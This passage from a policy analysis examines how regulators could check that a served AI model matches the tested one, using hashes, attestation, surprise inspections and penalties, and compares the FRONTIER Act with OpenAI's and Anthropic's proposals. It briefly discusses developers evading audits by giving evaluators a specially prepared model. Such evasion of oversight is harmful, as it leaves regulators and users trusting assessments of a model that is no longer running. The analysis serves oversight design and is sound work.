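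An attestation covers only what the software includes in it. An attestation of the weights alone would not reveal the June and July changes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signed statements that link the weights, the system prompt, the input and the output, so a new system prompt would be visible. The same method could cover the list of tools and the reasoning budget. Signed statements for individual answers would also reveal the August routing, as long as the developer had to provide one for every answer. Otherwise, the developer could send some requests to a different model and leave those answers unsigned.

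### Which evidence would reveal the five changes

The table treats each change as the only difference from the model released on 1 March, and assumes that the inspector has saved answers and a hash of the weights from that version. From outside, the inspector would probably see shorter answers after the June instruction to be brief, but might mistake the change for retraining. The larger budget in July could lead to longer waits and better scores on hard questions. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a method for auditing reasoning effort through an API.

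| Change in 2027 | Questions through the public interface | Deposited hash of the weights | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April: post-training | Probably, but not what caused the difference | Yes | Yes |
| 3 May: quantisation | Perhaps; results for quantised copies conflict | Yes | Yes, and it can show which model the copy came from |
| 1 June: system prompt and tools | Probably for the prompt; for the tools only if the model uses them on the test questions | No | Only if the signed statement covers both |
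| 1 July: computing budget | Probably, on hard questions | No | Only if the signed statement covers the budget |
| 2 August: routing to a smaller model | With thousands of questions, or a few hundred if the inspector can run the tested weights | Only if the inspector also finds the smaller model's servers | Yes, if every answer has a signed statement |

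## Inspection powers and penalties that would make the duty enforceable

An inspector can compare the hashes of the tested and served models only if the developer deposited a hash when the model was tested, kept the tested weights and gives access to its servers. No AI law in force requires all three. The EU's AI Office can ask for access to servers but has no deposited hash to compare with the model running on them, and the American states have no routine right to inspect servers. Companies, researchers and members of Congress proposed new rules in 2025 and 2026 that would fill some of these gaps. The main bill before Congress would give outside assessors wide access and impose daily fines, but it doesn't require a deposited hash or provide for surprise inspections.

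### What a checkable duty needs

A checkable duty has eight parts, beginning with a definition of the version it covers. The definition should list everything that shapes the model's answers: the weights, system prompt, tools, filters, reasoning budget and routing rules. A product name is not enough, because developers change models without renaming them.

Enforcement also requires a record deposited at the time of the test. The assessor should calculate and keep the hashes, so that the developer can't substitute different ones later. The developer must also keep the tested weights, which costs little even for a very large model.

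The third part is a log of later changes, and the fourth is advance notice of material ones. An inspector can use the log to work out what should be running today. Advance notice gives the assessor time to test a new version before the public gets it, but the delay is worthwhile only for changes that could make the model more dangerous. Someone other than the developer should decide which changes qualify.

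The fifth part is a right to inspect without warning. With a week's notice, a developer that had switched to a cheaper model could reload the tested weights, pass the inspection and switch back. The sixth part is limited protection for trade secrets. Developers will resist inspections that could leak their methods, but a broad secrecy rule would let them refuse almost any request.

Enforcing the duty also requires an independent assessor and a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule. An assessor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. If the fine is smaller than the gain, the developer profits even when the regulator catches every violation.

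### Who is proposing new rules

The main bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. The bill relies on licensed private assessors called independent verification organisations. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this approach, says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that it developed the idea.

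Two companies that such a law would regulate have written proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and criticises it provision by provision. Anthropic published a framework the same month and later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Both companies want federal law to replace at least some state rules, which would spare them from complying with several regimes at once. Anthropic also had other interests at stake in June. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, in The Next Web, reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it.

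The other proposals come from people with less direct commercial interests. California's governor commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which appeared in June 2025 and influenced SB 53. One of its three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside audits. Some of its contributors work for organisations that could carry out or sell such audits, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The Federation of American Scientists proposed outside assessors for the federal hacking tests under Executive Order 14409.

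### Which changes would need a new assessment

The FRONTIER Act, like the three state laws, requires a public report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but only the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification. It defines one as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is partly circular, because the developer has to judge whether an assessment is necessary before it knows whether the rule applies. The words "how such model is deployed" also fit the June tools in the running example better than the April training. However, the bill's definition of a frontier model mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining can count too.

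A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set the criteria by regulation. The Under Secretary could resolve most of the uncertainty by naming specific changes, including quantisation and routing.

For the largest developers, the bill also requires a verifier to notify the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days of concluding that a change to a model has invalidated an earlier favourable finding. But the bill doesn't require the developer to tell the verifier about every update. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a substantial modification.

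OpenAI's blueprint calls for "clear thresholds" for deciding when a later version needs another evaluation, but doesn't suggest any. The California report recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. Such a system could reveal a dangerous update, but only after an incident had occurred.

Brundage and colleagues propose a better way to handle silent updates. Every audit finding would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. Automated monitoring would check for "configuration drift", meaning settings that differ from those the auditor examined. If an audit assumed that the model had no web browser, its findings would lapse when the developer added one. Under most existing rules, the old result stands until somebody shows that the change matters.

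### Who would do the checking

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months. The verifier can request timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs for its work. That access should let it hash the weights on a server. The developer chooses the verifier, but Commerce can revoke the licence of one that lacks independence or approves models with inadequate protections. Large developers below those thresholds need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

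Anthropic's draft is weaker on this point. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators under the draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. A developer that wanted to hide something about its updates would choose an evaluator that didn't ask for server logs.

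Khan questions whether private assessors are necessary. With roughly five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently. As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements with the government restrict outside work. These centres don't depend on developers' money, already have secure facilities and would leave the final decision to federal agencies. But because the government funds them, they might hesitate to criticise the agencies whose tests they were assessing.

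Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how thorough an audit is. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the company. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception only at AAL-4, and the paper considers neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet.

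No auditor can yet guarantee that a developer isn't deceiving evaluators by giving them a specially prepared model. A narrower claim, such as "these twenty servers hold the tested weights", is much easier to verify. An auditor could check it today by comparing hashes, without certifying the honesty of the whole company.

### Who could stop a changed model

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Frequent model updates would make this worse, because each version that needed another evaluation would add to CAISI's workload.

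Anthropic's June framework would have let the government block or reverse deployments that failed a test. Under its October draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to do so, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Serving an untested version would not by itself meet that standard.

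Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him and replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. Cimino's worry is reasonable, since the government restricted Anthropic's own models in June without a clear legal process. But letting a court quickly review an order after Commerce issues it would address that worry without making Commerce win a case first.

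The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what Mowshowitz wants. It would let the Secretary of Commerce immediately suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days unless a final one replaced it. By default, the order would also cover fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions, so a developer couldn't avoid it by altering the weights. The bill has no comparable rule that ties an approval to the version the verifier assessed.

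The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party verification. States could still set terms for the AI they buy, so a state agency could require a deposited hash in its own contracts. The bill would penalise developers for false statements in three documents: the transparency report, the disclosure statement that large developers file with Commerce each year, and the report that the largest developers send Commerce after an assessment. The hypothetical developer's link to outdated results appears in none of these, so it would not break those rules.

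| Part of the duty | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Covered version | "Substantial modification", with criteria to follow | Thresholds for later versions, still to be set |
| Record from the test | Assessment reports and supporting materials for five years; no hash | Not mentioned |
| Log of changes | No | Not mentioned |
| Notice before changes | Public report by the day of release | Evaluation before release, above the thresholds |
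| Inspection without warning | No, but verifiers get timely access on request | Not mentioned |
| Trade secrets | Redactions, which Commerce can review in assessment reports | Redactions |
| Assessor | Licensed verifier that the developer hires | CAISI, assessors it certifies and an annual auditor |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount |

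### A specimen clause

A legislature could fill the remaining gaps with a clause that combines a deposited hash with a change duty:

Under this clause, the regulator appoints an independent assessor, and developers pay for the assessor through a levy based on revenue. The assessor tests the model and deposits hashes of its weights, system prompt, tools, filters, reasoning limit and routing rules. The developer keeps the tested weights until five years after it stops serving the model. It may serve only a deposited version or one that it has changed under this clause, and it logs every change, with the new hashes, before users get it. If a change involves new training, a new tool, a reasoning limit above the tested one or a different model, the developer gives the assessor the finished version 30 days before users get it. The assessor may extend this period once, by 15 days. The developer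 may not serve the version if it exceeds the risk limits that the assessor set at the first test. For any other change, the developer runs the tests that the assessor has prescribed and goes ahead if the results are within the limits. The developer may repair a safeguard or restore an earlier permitted version at once, but it must tell the assessor within 24 hours. The assessor may check any server on the premises without warning, but may not remove a copy of the weights. A developer that breaks this clause pays $1 million a day or three times what it gained, whichever is more.

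Because the limits date from the first test, a developer can't move far from the tested model through a series of small updates. If the assessor also tests a version without safeguards, it should deposit separate hashes for that version.

| Change planned for 2027 | Rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April: post-training | 4 | Hand over the finished model on 5 April and wait until at least 5 May |
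| 3 May: quantisation | 5 | Pass the prescribed tests, then release on schedule |
| 1 June: system prompt and tools | 5 for the prompt, 4 for the tools | Test the new prompt; hand over the version with tools by 2 May |
| 1 July: computing budget | 4, unless the January test already used the larger budget | Hand over the new settings by 1 June |
| 2 August: routing to a smaller model | 4 | Hand over the smaller model by 3 July |

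The clause permits all five changes if the test results are good enough. Only the April training has to be late, because the assessor can't test a model that is still in training. The developer can prepare the other versions in advance and keep to its schedule, unless the assessor needs the extra 15 days. Submitting the retrained model and its 4-bit copy together may be simpler.

### How large the penalty has to be

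A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × fine > savings from the breach.

The savings in this example are assumptions. Suppose the developer takes in $20 billion a year and spends $4 million a day on answering requests. Quantisation cuts that cost by 40%, or $1.6 million a day. Alternatively, a smaller model costs a quarter as much per request and handles a tenth of the traffic, which saves

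0.1 × 0.75 × $4 million = $300,000 a day.

By 31 December, quantisation would have saved $388.8 million over 243 days, and routing $45.6 million over 152 days. The table shows how likely detection has to be before each fine outweighs the savings, assuming that the change breaks the rule in question and the authorities impose the maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Routing | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|
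| California: $1 million for one violation | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 million a day | 30% | No chance is high enough |
| EU: 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million | 8% | 65% |
| Specimen clause: $1 million a day or three times the gain | 30% | 33% |

A fixed daily fine does not deter a developer from serving a quantised version of the tested model, because the developer saves more each day than it could be fined. Linking the fine to the savings solves this for companies of any size, but the regulator then has to estimate the savings from the developer's accounts.

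Better inspection can do more than a larger fine. Suppose the smaller model runs on 5% of the developer's servers, and an inspector checks 20 servers at random. The chance of finding at least one that runs it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

After five monthly inspections, the regulator would have a more than 99% chance of detecting the breach, provided that the developer can't hide servers from the sample. If the regulator relied on a whistleblower instead and had only a 5% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $912 million to deter the same breach.

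The specimen clause would be harsh on honest mistakes. Anthropic presumably saved no money through its faults of August 2025, but under the clause a similar fault that changed a deposited component could cost a developer $1 million a day. A regulator should be able to reduce the fine for a developer that reports an accident promptly, because otherwise the developer would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

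### Objections to the duty

Developers could object that testing delays safety fixes, although the clause exempts urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's to GPT-4o in April 2025. But a developer might describe an ordinary upgrade as a repair, and some real repairs need new training that also changes other abilities. The assessor would therefore have to test versions released as repairs soon after release. The clause would still delay useful but non-urgent updates for users, by a month or more when the updates involve training.

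Inspections could also expose the weights to theft, because anyone with access to a server could leak them. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose reasonable security rules on verifiers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on site. To check the version, the inspector could run a program that reads the weights but outputs only their hash. This leaves some risk, though probably less than giving outside evaluators a full copy.

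The burden on small developers depends on who pays and where the threshold lies. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth for start-ups that reach the frontier. A levy based on revenue would charge small companies less, and hashing costs almost nothing, but a small company would still lose a month whenever it retrained its model. Exempting small companies is also risky, because a model's harm doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the new office could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods made dangerous models cheaper to build, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself.

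The most serious practical objection is that the regulator may not have enough staff. An earlier version of the bill authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law and AI. The FRONTIER Act specifies no such amount, and the LessWrong post predicts an "underpowered" office. Khan adds that money for computing matters less than the cost of hiring experts who can earn more in industry.

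Version checks need far fewer experts than evaluations do. Hashing the weights of a 2-terabyte model takes 17 minutes, so one inspector could check 20 servers in under six hours. The clause also saves experts' time by letting developers run the prescribed tests for minor changes. But someone has to evaluate each retrained model, and a regulator that couldn't do so within 45 days would end up allowing it, much as under OpenAI's blueprint.

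Finally, a law that prescribes one technical method may become outdated. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The specimen clause could instead require "a reliable record of the exact version" and let the regulator list acceptable methods. The list would include hashes now, and attestation could replace some visits once secure hardware can withstand tampering by its owner. The regulator would need the power to update the list. Under Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so Congress would have to pass a new law to replace an outdated method.
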